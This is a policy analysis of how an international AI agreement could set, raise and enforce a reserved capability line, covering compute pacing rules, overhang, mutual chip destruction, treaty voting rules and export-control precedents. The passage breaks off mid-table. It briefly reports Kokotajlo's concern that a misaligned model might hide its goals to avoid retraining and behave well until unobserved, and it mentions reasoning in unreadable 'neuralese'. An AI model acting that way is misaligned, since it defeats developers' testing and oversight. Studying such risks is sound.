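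Many smuggled chips, however, probably run in large, visible data centres, where inspectors could count them. If smuggling stops, the 2025 stock's share of the total will also fall, to about 0.7% of the 100 million H100-equivalents forecast for December 2027. The main problem is that Plan A relies partly on manufacturers' customer records to trace chips, and Epoch AI's estimate suggests that those records miss many of the chips in China.

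Some people think a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in, say, two years. Kokotajlo replies that the large legal projects could then do it in a few months, so the present race would be even more dangerous than he believes. If progress instead depends heavily on compute, hidden projects are slow and governments have time. This is a good argument for limiting the large projects under either assumption. But it doesn't show that a slowdown will last, and if small clusters turn out to be enough, an agency would have to plan on a much shorter slowdown.

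#### Countries outside the agreement

Rivals outside the agreement also limit how slowly the line can rise. The AI Futures Project estimates that America leads China by four to eight months in raw capability. If American companies stopped completely, it estimates, China would need longer than that to catch up, about a year, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. A consortium without China could therefore hold its members' companies back for perhaps a year before it lost the lead. An agreement that included China might allow a delay of years or even decades.

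Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, so the United States would lose less ground to China than it seems.

### The risks of going too fast

When 80,000 Hours asked why companies couldn't fix each safety problem in a month or two as it came up, Kokotajlo said that some failures stay hidden. A capable model with the wrong goals might realise that revealing them would get it retrained, and behave well until it no longer had to. Ordinary testing would then give developers no warning. He also expects methods to change several times on the way to superintelligence, and any of these changes might force a developer to stop and start again. Safer designs may need more compute or longer training. He doubts that even a decade would be enough if only humans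 did the research.

The AI Futures Project worries most that, under its own plan, regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake. Raising the line more slowly gives them more time to study each generation of models and hear from critics, including rival companies with an interest in exposing a weak safety argument.

Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* collects responses from critics who think the plan is still too fast. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written, because he thinks people working with AIs on alignment are likely to settle on wrong answers and proceed anyway. He would prefer a complete shutdown, and thinks Plan A's best chance is that it might produce evidence that persuades governments a shutdown is needed. Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts of the scenario, would prefer a slower handover to AI, and its authors agree.

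Others think there is nothing to slow down. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the scenario implausible because he doesn't believe superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Alexander accepts that the plan makes no sense if AI will only produce a few useful inventions in the 2040s. A person's preferred g therefore depends mainly on how dangerous they expect the next levels to be, which the arithmetic can't determine.

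The scenario puts the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5–20%. Kokotajlo, one of its authors, puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if they do.

### What pacing rules would do to progress

Agencies can also slow developers by limiting how they use their compute, without specifying a capability level. The AI Futures Project has modelled two such rules for American companies.

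Under the first rule, companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. That leaves 5% for making AI more capable. The model assumes that some of the safety research also improves capabilities, adding the equivalent of another 5% of compute, so the effective share is 10%. It applies the rule from the point when AI fully automates software engineering, and its other settings come from the median forecasts of two members of the group. Under the second rule, companies would have to wait nine months before using a new model in AI research.

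A fixed share of compute slows progress mostly while models are still relatively weak, whereas the nine-month rule allows faster progress at that stage and slows it more once models are stronger.

A rule that slows all progress by the same factor adds the least time to the fastest stages. Suppose that without any rule the first stage takes 12 months and a later, more dangerous stage takes 2, because stronger AIs do more of the research. A rule that makes everything three times slower adds 24 months to the first stage but only 4 to the later one. Anyone who thinks that most of the danger is in the later stage, and that more capable AIs can also do more useful safety work then, would want more of the delay to fall there. The group makes this criticism of its own compute rule.

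A reserved line with a constant g is better in this respect because it prevents the later stage from speeding up by itself. But it still allows as much growth in the most dangerous year as in the safest. An agency could lower g as the line approaches the abilities that worry it, for instance from 4 to 2 to 1.2. Plan A roughly does this, allowing rapid growth first and then none.

The size of the slowdown is much less certain than its shape. Speaking off the top of his head, Kokotajlo guessed that companies now spend about half their compute on research and training, and that cutting this to 20% would slow progress by 25–50%. This is compatible with another estimate by his group, which Davidson quotes, that ten times as much compute makes AI-driven progress about five times faster. By that rule, cutting research compute from 50% to 20% would nearly halve the pace of progress, and cutting it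 to 10% would reduce the pace to about a third. Both estimates come from the same small circle of forecasters, so their agreement is modest support.

Companies could also evade a rule about compute shares by generating training data before the rule began, or by having an outside customer generate it for them. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data, and would have auditors inside the companies check compliance.

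The group agrees that companies should slow down sharply by the time AI can replace all their software engineers. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to start slowing down aggressively now. Officials learn how to manage a slowdown by starting early, but this uses more of the available delay on weaker models.

### Overhang

A limit on capability does not by itself stop companies from buying chips or researchers from having ideas, so the overhang it leaves includes unused methods as well as unused compute.

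In the Plan A scenario, the world's AI compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and about another 100-fold by 2040, while governments hold back the kind of software progress that would let AI rapidly improve itself. Davidson thinks this would create a very large amount of what he calls "dry tinder". He compares it to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with wooden structures to study the fire.

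He then applies the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes that self-improvement five times faster.

| When the agreement fails | Growth in compute since about 2030 | Speed-up | Length of a process that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100-fold | 25-fold | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000-fold | About 600-fold | Less than a day |

The requirement that companies publish their research adds to the problem posed by chips, because a government or company that broke the agreement could immediately use every method that the others had agreed not to use. More countries and companies would also have enough compute to try. Each would have to worry that another might start first, which is itself a reason to cheat.

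Whether this makes Plan A worse than no plan depends on what would happen without it. Davidson points out that if an unrestricted race would almost certainly end in disaster, making it faster does little extra harm. But if the chance of extinction without Plan A were only 10%, because a shortage of compute would have kept progress slow, Plan A could raise the risk a lot by removing the shortage.

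The largest speed-up is probably exaggerated. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some steps, such as a week-long experiment, take the same time no matter how many chips there are. Compressing a year into a day would require avoiding nearly every such delay. Even two months would be far too fast for most governments, though, so the objection weakens Davidson's numbers more than his conclusion.

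#### Destroying the extra chips

The AI Futures Project's plan addresses this problem through what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that each could easily seize or destroy the other's. The chips would also need regular coded messages from the rival country to keep working. If the agreement failed, both sides would lose the chips built under it and return roughly to where they had started.

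Davidson doubts this would work in time. Inspectors might need days to notice a violation, and by then the violator might have finished its new model or copied it elsewhere. It could also have disabled the shutdown mechanism or sent troops to protect its data centres.

His greatest doubt is whether the other side would go through with it. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects any attack to bring one in return. But if China destroys American data centres, it can expect to lose its own, so the threat of retaliation discourages China from enforcing the agreement. Mutual destruction would also leave China weaker relative to the United States. In the scenario, China has more than half as much compute by 2040, but only a tenth as much once both have lost their new chips. To prevent a quick recovery, each side would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and much of its robot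 industry.

Kokotajlo replied in the interview that the losses are meant to be huge. A country should destroy another's chips only to prevent something worse, not over a tariff. If other governments thought a project was probably safe and let it go ahead, the world would at least have had several years to examine the evidence, which he considers a great improvement on the present race.

This answers the worry that governments might use the threat too readily. It is a less convincing answer to the worry that a government might see a serious danger and still hesitate. Davidson argues that a few days of hesitation could be fatal, and governments facing the loss of most of their economy would have strong reasons to ask for a few more days.

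#### Limiting chips instead of methods

Davidson would at first do the opposite of Plan A. He would ban new data centres and chip factories and let capability rise slowly through better methods. If that agreement failed, a violator would still need years to build the extra hardware. His proposal resembles a fixed nominal compute line, which makes g about 2.8 if the halving time is eight months.

He accepts two drawbacks of better methods, which leak to hidden projects more easily than hardware does and may produce models that are harder to understand. Many current models write out their reasoning in words people can read, but a more efficient design might reason in numbers that nobody can follow, which researchers call "neuralese".

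Kokotajlo called the proposal reasonable and said he would be happy with a version of it. He still prefers growing hardware, because nobody can undo the discovery of a method and because existing safety techniques are more likely to keep working on a larger model of a familiar kind than on a new kind of model. Extra compute would also make it practical to use a safer design that is less efficient. If the only trustworthy design is ten times less efficient, a world with ten times more chips can still use it.

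Davidson's best argument for limiting hardware first is that this choice is easier to reverse. The agency can allow more chips later if the new methods prove dangerous, whereas if it lets hardware grow first, changing course would mean persuading governments and companies to destroy valuable data centres. For a reserved line, this favours limiting the total stock of chips early on, even if the agency later decides that hardware is the safer way to raise capability. The argument only covers where to start, and a large hidden project would weaken it, because hidden chips matter more when the total stock is small.

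### One large increment or many small ones

Suppose an agency has decided that outsiders may have about 1,000 times today's effective compute in five years. It can raise the line fourfold every year, which multiplies it by 1,024 in total, or freeze it for five years and then make the same total increase in one step.

The next table compares what would happen if the agreement failed partway through. It assumes that the world's compute grows 2.25-fold a year, the rate in AI 2027's forecast, and that better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every eight months. Together, these multiply the effective compute developers could use by about 6.4 each year. The table's figures are multiples of effective compute.

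| Years since the start | Permitted with yearly steps | Possible jump with yearly steps | Possible jump during the freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 16 | 2.5 | 40 |
| 3 | 64 | 4 | 260 |
| 4 | 256 | 6.4 | 1,600 |
| 5, before the freeze ends | 1,024 | 10 | 10,000 |

If the agreement failed after five years, a tenfold jump could follow under the yearly steps and a 10,000-fold jump under the freeze. The real gap would be smaller, because companies that could not train larger models would probably buy fewer chips, and researchers would discover fewer of the methods that need large experiments. The chips would still exist under the yearly steps, so Davidson's worry about very fast self-improvement applies to both schedules unless the agency also limits the supply of hardware.

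The planned rise at the end of the freeze is a problem even if the agreement holds. On the earlier assumption about the index, a 1,024-fold rise is worth about 39 points, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5. The public and those responsible for protecting it would have to adjust to all of that at once. If the line rose yearly instead, each step would be worth about 8 points.

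Small steps also limit how far outsiders can overshoot a dangerous level. Suppose a dangerous ability appears at 100 times the starting level, and nobody knows this beforehand. With yearly steps, outsiders pass that level when the line moves from 64 to 256, so they can overshoot it by a factor of 2.6 at most before the agency sees the problem and stops. With one large increment, they can overshoot it by a factor of ten, and many companies may do so in the same month. This advantage depends on the danger being visible. If models hide it, as Kokotajlo fears, the agency may wrongly believe that each small step is safe.

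A freeze is still the better choice when the line is already close to the dangerous level. If the dangerous ability appeared at twice the starting level, the first fourfold step would go past it, while a freeze would give five years to prepare, which the consortium could use to study stronger models. When the freeze ended, the agency would not have to raise the line by the full amount in one day. Fourfold steps every three months would produce the same increase in 15 months, with four chances to stop before the last step.

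Plan A itself freezes AI at the level of top human experts for several years, then makes a very large increment to superintelligence. The pause can continue indefinitely if researchers have not solved alignment, and Alexander would wait until 2100 if the AIs that governments had come to trust said they needed that long. In the scenario, AI self-improvement starts soon after the handover in 2040, but he says this timing is only for the sake of the story.

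## Who decides each increment

A growth rate for the capability line, such as fourfold a year, takes effect only when a body with power over the line adopts it. The proposals give that power to very different bodies, and several do not specify how their chosen body would vote.

### A consortium or a conference of states

Miotti's *Taking control* would let the consortium choose the first threshold and update it as methods improve. Member governments would meet at least once a year to "discuss possible changes", which gives them no power to make or block a change. The paper also reverses the risks of setting the threshold too low and too high. It warns that outsiders could develop AGI if the threshold is too low, although a lower threshold forbids more.

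Miotti's draft treaty divides responsibility for the thresholds between its member states and an international agency. Under Article III the states review the upper threshold in Geneva every year, while Article VI makes the agency "responsible for adjusting" both thresholds. If the states wanted the upper threshold at 5 × 10^23 FLOP and the agency wanted it at 2 × 10^24, neither article determines which would apply. The treaty takes effect 60 days after a second country ratifies it, but it commits members only to negotiate about creating the agency. Until those talks succeed, only the yearly conference could change the threshold, and it has no voting rule. Under the general law of treaties, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, so any government that rejected a change could keep the old threshold.

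### Two governments with a veto each

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts the United States and China in charge. They are the first members of its Executive Council, which acts only by consensus, and each can veto the decisions of the technical body below it. The Council appoints that body's Director-General and can remove them. When waiting would be a security risk, the Director-General can change a compute threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

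The draft is less clear about ordinary changes. Article IV lets the technical body "modify" the thresholds by the procedure in Article III, but outside emergencies Article III only lets it propose changes. Article XIV lets it change definitions subject to the Council's veto. If both governments stay silent, a new threshold takes effect if the Council only has a veto, but the old one stays in place if the Council must approve changes.

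MIRI presents consensus as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits. Consensus does make the limits harder to raise, but a government that wants more capability below the line can also get it by vetoing cuts while methods improve. The agreement relies on its research ban to prevent such improvements, so the veto does more damage the less effective the ban is.

Other members have little say. They may recommend amendments, which the Council is "not obligated to adopt", and attend a review conference every three years. They can also raise a concern about how another member is carrying out the agreement. That member must reply within five days, but the Council rules on the dispute. A country leaving the agreement must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, surrender its large chip clusters or have them disabled. The Council could expand, but each new Council member would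 add a veto, and the MIRI agreement is meant to keep the number of governments involved small so that the rules can change quickly.

In Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, the United States and China raise the ceiling together. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", who accept the rules in return for data centres, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. The scenario has no procedure for settling disagreements between the two governments.

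*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted on LessWrong, first objects that the deal has no procedure for settling ordinary disagreements. In the passage it quotes, the two leaders "bargain and threaten", and countries end up banning whatever a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", considers unsafe. The critic doubts that governments would sign a deal that lets each wreck the other's economy but lacks such a procedure. The critic suspects it is missing because a procedure that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing, and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote.

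One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better design. The author added that even muddling through case by case would be better than the current situation.

The missing procedure probably does less harm than the critic suggests when the two governments are deciding whether to raise the ceiling. If they can't agree, the ceiling stays where it is, and outsiders gain nothing from the delay because Plan A's ceiling limits capability instead of compute. The missing procedure is a more serious problem when one government thinks the last increment was a mistake and wants to reverse it, because delay then favours the government that wants to keep it.

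A voting rule also has little force over a country that can easily do without the agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines chips with built-in devices that enforce agreed rules. An international body would limit the size of clusters without such devices, raising the limit if those clusters proved easy to oversee and lowering it if they proved dangerous. But the scheme could not stop a country that makes its own chips from leaving the devices out, so governments would have to renegotiate the limit continuously. If an agency outvoted the United States or China, that country might leave.

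### What 52% of the votes can do

The most exact voting rules are in Forethought's draft treaty for a project called Intelsat for AGI. Any change to the 10^27 FLOP threshold is "up to Intelsat for AGI", where votes are proportional to equity. The United States holds 52% of the equity, the eight other founding members hold 15% between them, and 10% is for countries in good standing. Later investors can buy the remaining 23%, but companies that invest get no votes.

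Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. The treaty's list of them includes the choice of company to build the AI, the release of models and their weights, amendments to the treaty, and enforcement. The compute threshold is not on the list, and changing it is presumably not an amendment, because the treaty already lets the project vary it. Decisions that are not major need only a simple majority, so on this reading the United States could raise or lower the threshold without any other country's support. It could also approve individual training runs above the threshold, since those approvals are not on the list either.

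The list begins with "include", so another founding member could argue that moving the line is a major decision even though the treaty does not list it as one. The table shows what would change if that argument succeeded, assuming the United States holds 52% of the votes.

| How the project classes an increment | What the United States needs | Who else can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision | Its own votes | Nobody |
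| Major decision under the draft treaty | Another 14.7% of the votes | Countries with more than a third of the votes |
| Major decision under the note that accompanies the draft | Another 14.7% of the votes, and the agreement of five other founding members | Countries with more than a third of the votes, or any four founding members |

Together, the other eight founders hold just enough votes to give the United States its two-thirds majority. Under the draft treaty, even all eight voting together could not block an increment. Forethought's accompanying note also requires two thirds of the founding members to agree, so Japan, Germany, South Korea and the Netherlands could together block one.

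The shares without votes could also let the United States pass even major decisions alone under the draft treaty. If companies bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the equity would carry votes, and the American 52% would be 67.5% of the votes, which is enough to do so. The same could happen early on, before anyone had bought the 23%. Forethought probably does not intend this, since the accompanying note gives the United States "52% of votes", but the treaty would need to cap the American share of votes explicitly.

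Treating every change as a major decision would stop the United States from raising the line for its companies against everyone else's wishes. But countries with slightly over a third of the votes could also block a cut to the number, and the permitted capability would then rise. A better rule might require two thirds to raise the permitted capability and a simple majority to lower it. The United States could then lower the line alone, and other members might suspect it of protecting the monopoly. But enforcement would still be a major decision, so the United States would need their support to punish anyone who ignored the cut.

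### The conflict of interest

A consortium that sets the capability line decides when its own competitors may enter the market. Members of Intelsat for AGI would receive profits in proportion to their investment, so roughly half would go to the United States, which would also have most of the votes. Postponing an increment would prolong those profits.

How much the consortium stands to lose from an increment depends on its lead. If it is two years ahead, it can let outsiders reach its old level and still keep the customers who want the best model. If it is only a few months ahead, it could lose most of its business. A short lead also puts outsiders closer to abilities that nobody has studied for long, so there may be a good safety reason to wait. From outside, it would be hard to tell whether the consortium was delaying for safety or to protect its business.

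In Miotti's plan, the consortium also certifies the regulators who supervise companies below the line, and its research would supply most of the evidence about AI systems above it. A government that suspected the consortium of exaggerating the danger would have few other sources to check.

People outside the project have the opposite interest. A company held below the line loses sales while it waits, and its government loses tax revenue. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects companies to work hard to meet the formal conditions for a higher limit, without regard to their purpose, and says that others might spend money to keep the limit after development had become safe.

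Some governments would face both kinds of pressure at once. Forethought proposes that the project contract the development work to one or more companies, and suggests Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A company with a contract would gain from the monopoly, while an American company without one would want the line raised. Both would lobby the United States over its vote on each increment.

#### Separating the developer from the line-setter

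The obvious remedy is for one body to build the AI and another to set the line. The MIRI agreement's technical body could be a model for the second, since it inspects and tests and has no products to sell. The body setting the line would need its own budget, because if it were paid out of the consortium's profits, it would share the consortium's interest. Contracting a company to build the AI, as Forethought suggests, does not separate the two roles, because the project still owns the models and sets the threshold.

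If a separate agency set the line, it would know less than the consortium about the systems above it. Partly for this reason, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* recommended that its proposed atomic authority do research as well as inspection. A separate agency would therefore need its own staff inside the consortium's laboratories, with access to unreleased models and failed experiments. Otherwise, despite its legal independence, it would depend on whatever the consortium chose to show it.

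#### Outside assessors

Finke considers requiring a council of AI safety experts to approve each higher limit, but expects governments to resist this as a loss of sovereignty. A council might care more about rogue AI and less about unemployment than a particular government does, or it might be more cautious than any government.

Narrower questions would avoid some of this. The experts could report whether well-paid attackers got harmful output from a model in a fixed amount of time, instead of estimating the chance of catastrophe over 25 years. Governments would then decide whether the result was good enough. That seems a sensible division of labour, because experts have no special authority over how much risk a country should accept. It would still be hard to find enough qualified people without ties to an AI company.

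#### Published reasons

The MIRI agreement requires the Council to send all members an explanation of every amendment it proposes. But changing a compute threshold does not require an amendment, so the United States and China could do it without explaining why. The technical body gives those two governments all the information it holds, while other members may get only a summary of the test results.

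Extending the duty to explain would be easy. The agency could publish the old and new numbers, the vote, the halving time it assumed and the strongest objection it received. It would have to keep some evidence secret, such as the details of how a model helped with a pathogen, but it could show this to every government with a vote. Publishing the rest would make it harder to disguise a commercial motive as a safety concern.

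#### Appeal

None of these drafts lets a company or a smaller country appeal against the line to an independent body. Under MIRI's draft, the Council hears disputes, including disputes about limits it approved. Miotti's draft leaves disputes between countries to negotiation or "other peaceful means".

An appeal panel could check whether the agency had followed its procedure, disclosed conflicts of interest and considered the evidence, without judging the risk itself. During an appeal, the lower of the two disputed numbers should apply, because a company that won could still train its model a few months late.

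### If nobody reaches a decision

Governments will often fail to agree, and the rule for what happens when they do can matter more than the size of the majority required. Suppose the line starts at 10^25 FLOP, the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, and no vote passes for two years.

| Default | The number after two years (FLOP) | Permitted effective compute (FLOP) |
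|---|---|---|
| The number stays until a majority changes it | 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| Permitted effective compute grows fourfold a year unless enough members object | 2 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| The number falls automatically as methods improve | 1.25 × 10^24 | 10^25 |

Keeping the number by default favours governments that want a looser line, even though it looks neutral. They can get an eightfold increase in permitted effective compute without winning a vote, as long as they can block every cut. This default would be much closer to neutral if a frozen test defined the line.

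A line that rises unless enough members object prevents delay by governments that are merely slow or distracted. But objectors would have to argue that a level is dangerous before anyone outside the project has built models at that level. The number of objections required also matters. Under the plan in Intelsat for AGI, if stopping an increment took a third of the votes, the United States could always do so alone, while the eight other founders together could not.

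Letting the number fall automatically comes closest to keeping the rule as strict as it was, as long as somebody keeps the estimate of the halving time up to date. Outsiders would have good reason to object if the consortium did the updating. A modest compromise is to let the number fall automatically, use an independent estimate of the halving time, and require a vote for any increase in permitted capability.

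Finke recommends a very different default for a compute limit that binds everyone. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. Members would have to approve the conditions, because an organisation deciding alone might be too lax for some governments and too strict for others. If members could not agree within the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. If they could not agree on an extension, the limit would presumably expire.

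A fixed term gives any government opposed to the limit a reason to stall. Finke assumes that China and all the NATO countries have signed, 33 governments in total, but suggests that a chosen group of them could be enough to approve the conditions. Finke also acknowledges that under a fixed term, companies expecting the limit to end would prepare to expand, and lobbyists would know when to apply pressure. A limit that continued until members replaced it would be safer, although fewer governments might sign it.

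A member that lost a vote could also leave. Finke would allow withdrawal on four months' notice after extraordinary events, because the fastest construction of a large data centre so far took about that long. Miotti's treaty sets the notice period at six months. A short notice period makes it easier to join, but it lets every large member credibly threaten to leave before each vote.

### How other treaties change technical limits

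The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets its members tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new treaty. A member must propose the change six months before the meeting. If members cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing countries and the other countries voting. The change binds every member, including those that voted against it, six months after formal notification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

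The International Maritime Organization uses tacit acceptance for most technical rules in its convention on safety at sea. After a two-thirds vote adopts a change, governments have a set period, at least a year, in which to object. The change fails only if objections come from more than a third of them, or from countries that together have at least half of the world's merchant shipping. Otherwise it takes effect six months after the period ends. An earlier version of the convention required two thirds of governments to accept each change explicitly, and the changes adopted between 1966 and 1973 never took effect because too few governments accepted them.

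The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the MIRI agreement cites as a possible model, also separates technical changes from amendments. If its executive council recommends a technical change and no member objects within 90 days, the change counts as approved. If any member objects, the change goes to the full conference.

The 42 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement coordinate export controls on arms and sensitive technology, and they make decisions by consensus. They review the control lists every year, but the lists are not legally binding, and each government puts them into national law on its own schedule.

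The last column of the table shows how much improvements in methods would increase permitted effective compute while a cut to a reserved line went through each procedure, assuming the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months.

| Procedure | Usual time for a change | Growth in permitted effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, technical change without objection | About 9 months from the council's recommendation | 2.2-fold |
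| Montreal Protocol, adjustment | About 12 months from the proposal | 2.8-fold |
| International Maritime Organization, tacit acceptance | At least 18 months from adoption | 4.8-fold or more |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Up to a year for the next review, then national legislation | 2.8-fold or more after a year's wait |

Finke points out that ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear, while AI development is fast and exponential. Changes to a reserved line therefore can't depend on a Montreal-style vote each time methods improve. But much of the Montreal Protocol's effect comes from cuts that its members scheduled years in advance and later voted to speed up. A consortium's members could likewise adopt a schedule of cuts and vote to correct it.

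The Protocol's double majority would also suit a reserved line. Changing the line could require a majority of the countries with large AI developers and a majority of those without. The first group could not raise the line merely to help its companies, and the second could not keep it in place at no loss to itself. This version might be fairer, but it might never be adopted, because the United States would have to accept far less power than Forethought's proposal offers it.

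Tacit acceptance has a serious weakness when the compute line is being lowered. At the International Maritime Organization, a change does not bind a government that objected to it. If China objected to a lower line on those terms, Chinese companies could continue at the old one. The shipping threshold would also be a problem, because an AI version that counted chips instead of ships would probably give the United States a veto by itself. Tacit acceptance suits increases better, since a country that opted out would only hold its own developers to the stricter limit, though it would still be exposed to the risk from developers elsewhere.

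The Wassenaar Arrangement decides by consensus, so each of its 42 members, including Russia, has a veto. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, several members have introduced matching controls on their own instead of waiting for agreement. Export controls can still partly work when countries' rules differ, because each country's controls restrict what it sells. But if countries set a reserved capability line at different levels, developers could move to whichever country had the highest limit.

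The MIRI Director-General's emergency power allows faster cuts than any of these procedures, but an emergency cut lapses after thirty days, too soon for any of them to confirm it. Under Montreal's timing, it would lapse about eleven months before an ordinary vote could replace it. A consortium's treaty would therefore need to keep emergency cuts in force until the members vote, and set a deadline for the vote so that the agency could not keep a temporary cut in place indefinitely.

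## How thresholds have been revised in practice

No AI capabilities have ever been reserved to an international project, so the precedents come from other technical limits that governments have had to revise. From the early 1990s, the United States restricted exports of fast computers and strong encryption using numerical limits that technology kept overtaking. AI laws since 2023 contain compute thresholds that will also need updating eventually.

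### Fast computers

The United States required a licence to sell fast computers to countries such as China and Russia, which might use them to design weapons or break codes. It measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which, like FLOP/s, is a rate rather than a total. The president could change the speed above which a licence was required.

| Announced | Licence required above (MTOPS) |
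|---|---|
| Before September 1993 | 195 |
| September 1993 | 1,500 |
| In force from January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| July 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military ones |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers, 12,500 for military ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The first two figures defined a supercomputer, and the later ones applied to a group of countries that included China, India and Russia. The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in about eight years.

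The limit was raised unevenly. By a common rule of thumb, computers doubled in speed every 18 months, so they became about five times faster between January 1996 and July 1999, while the limit did not change. In 1999 Apple ran a television advertisement in which tanks surrounded its new desktop computer, and boasted that the government had classified the computer as a weapon. The first increase that year was less than twofold, and the civilian limit did not reach four times its 1996 level until August 2000. It then rose almost sevenfold in 17 months.

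#### The evidence for each rise

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined these decisions several times and usually criticised them. Officials had justified the 1996 change with a Stanford University study, which concluded that such computers were available worldwide and that governments lacked the resources to control them. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the study lacked evidence for either point. According to GAO, American manufacturers reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in the countries concerned. After the change, government licence approvals fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, GAO reported, and computer companies took over some of the work of checking their customers.

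Congress responded with a law that made the president justify each new level. The justification had to cover how easily buyers could get such computers from foreign countries, what military uses the computers had, and how those uses would affect national security. A new level could take effect only after 180 days, and Congress shortened this period to 60 days in 2000.

The rise to 190,000 MTOPS shows how little this requirement achieved. The increase began with a letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. The president's report to Congress named ten companies and predicted that servers at about the new level would be widely available by early 2002. GAO checked with the companies for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only one, Unisys, was making such servers. Officials had taken the forecast from the industry, and the Commerce Department told GAO that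 it lacked the resources for a formal study of foreign availability.

Officials had hardly examined the military implications of the 190,000 MTOPS threshold. Defense officials told GAO that they had based it on the market and on what the administration thought it could control. Computers at or below that level could do 98% of the Defense Department's own military computing, and a government study in 2001 had found that even 10,000 MTOPS would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers.

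The level rose anyway, because the law required a justification but did not make the rise depend on GAO accepting it. A treaty that requires "compelling evidence" for an increase could fail in the same way. To prevent that, the treaty would need to keep the old line in force until a body independent of the consortium and its competitors had accepted the evidence.

The harm done by the higher limit is harder to estimate. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 applications to export computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved all but one. Licensing those machines presumably served mainly to let officials set conditions on their use, and inspectors in China were already more than 700 checks behind. Raising a reserved line would change much more, because outsiders previously could not get permission to build above the old line.

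#### Clusters and a new measure

GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the control system ineffective because buyers could link many small, uncontrolled computers into a cluster that was faster than any machine they could import freely. Two years later the State Department used clusters as an argument for raising the limit. GAO then objected that clusters were difficult to run without a manufacturer's software, and that countries of concern had struggled to build them. A higher limit would let those countries import more powerful machines instead of building clusters. A Defense Department analysis had also concluded that a cluster was less capable than a single powerful machine.

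GAO's two positions are compatible, because a control that buyers can get around may still delay them. But clusters kept improving, and companies now train all the largest AI models on them. Counting the total compute used for each model closes this loophole legally, though inspectors would still have to find the chips.

By 2002 neither the government nor the industry considered MTOPS a valid measure of a computer's performance. GAO had recommended looking for better measures in 2000, but the Commerce Department replied two years later that replacing MTOPS would require a change in the law. The government finally switched to "Weighted TeraFLOPS" in 2006. This measure adds up the peak speed of a computer's processors, in trillions of 64-bit floating-point operations per second, after multiplying each by a weight:

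adjusted performance = 0.9 × speed of vector processors + 0.3 × speed of other processors

Vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, got the higher weight because they suited the scientific work that worried officials. The new limit was 0.75, so a computer with only ordinary processors could reach 2.5 trillion operations per second before it needed a licence. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the government had again not fully met the legal requirements for justifying the change. The limit kept rising under the new scale and had reached 29 by 2018.

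A treaty could avoid some of this delay by naming the measure in an annex that the agency can amend. But whoever changes the measure must also choose a new threshold, and can loosen the rule while appearing only to modernise it. If an agency moved from FLOP to an index score, for example, it should publish which existing models exceed the old threshold and which exceed the new one.

The United States has also tightened its limits on AI chip exports. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of AI chips that exceeded both a limit on computing speed and a limit on how fast they exchanged data with other chips. Within about a month Nvidia announced the A800, which it could sell in China because the chip computed as fast as the restricted A100 but exchanged data more slowly. Chinese companies could therefore legally buy chips that the rule was supposed to keep from them. In October 2023 the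 Commerce Department dropped the data-exchange test and added a measure of performance per unit of chip area.

Under all of these limits, anyone in the United States was still free to build a faster computer. When the limit rose, companies could export machines they were already selling at home, and officials could at least study those machines beforehand. Above a reserved line, only the consortium would have systems to study. The argument that foreign competitors would make the sale instead would also no longer apply if every country with advanced chips had joined, but it would apply again as soon as one left.

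### Encryption keys

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. An attacker can try every possible key, and each extra bit of key length doubles the number of keys:

number of possible keys = 2^(length in bits)

American intelligence agencies wanted to be able to read foreign messages, so the government restricted exports of encryption with long keys. From 1992 it had a fast approval process for certain products with keys of up to 40 bits. A 56-bit key takes 2^16, or about 65,500, times as much work to find as a 40-bit key.

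| Date | Public demonstration | Export rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | | Fast approval for some 40-bit products |
| August 1995 | A French researcher, Damien Doligez, breaks a 40-bit message from Netscape's web browser in eight days | |
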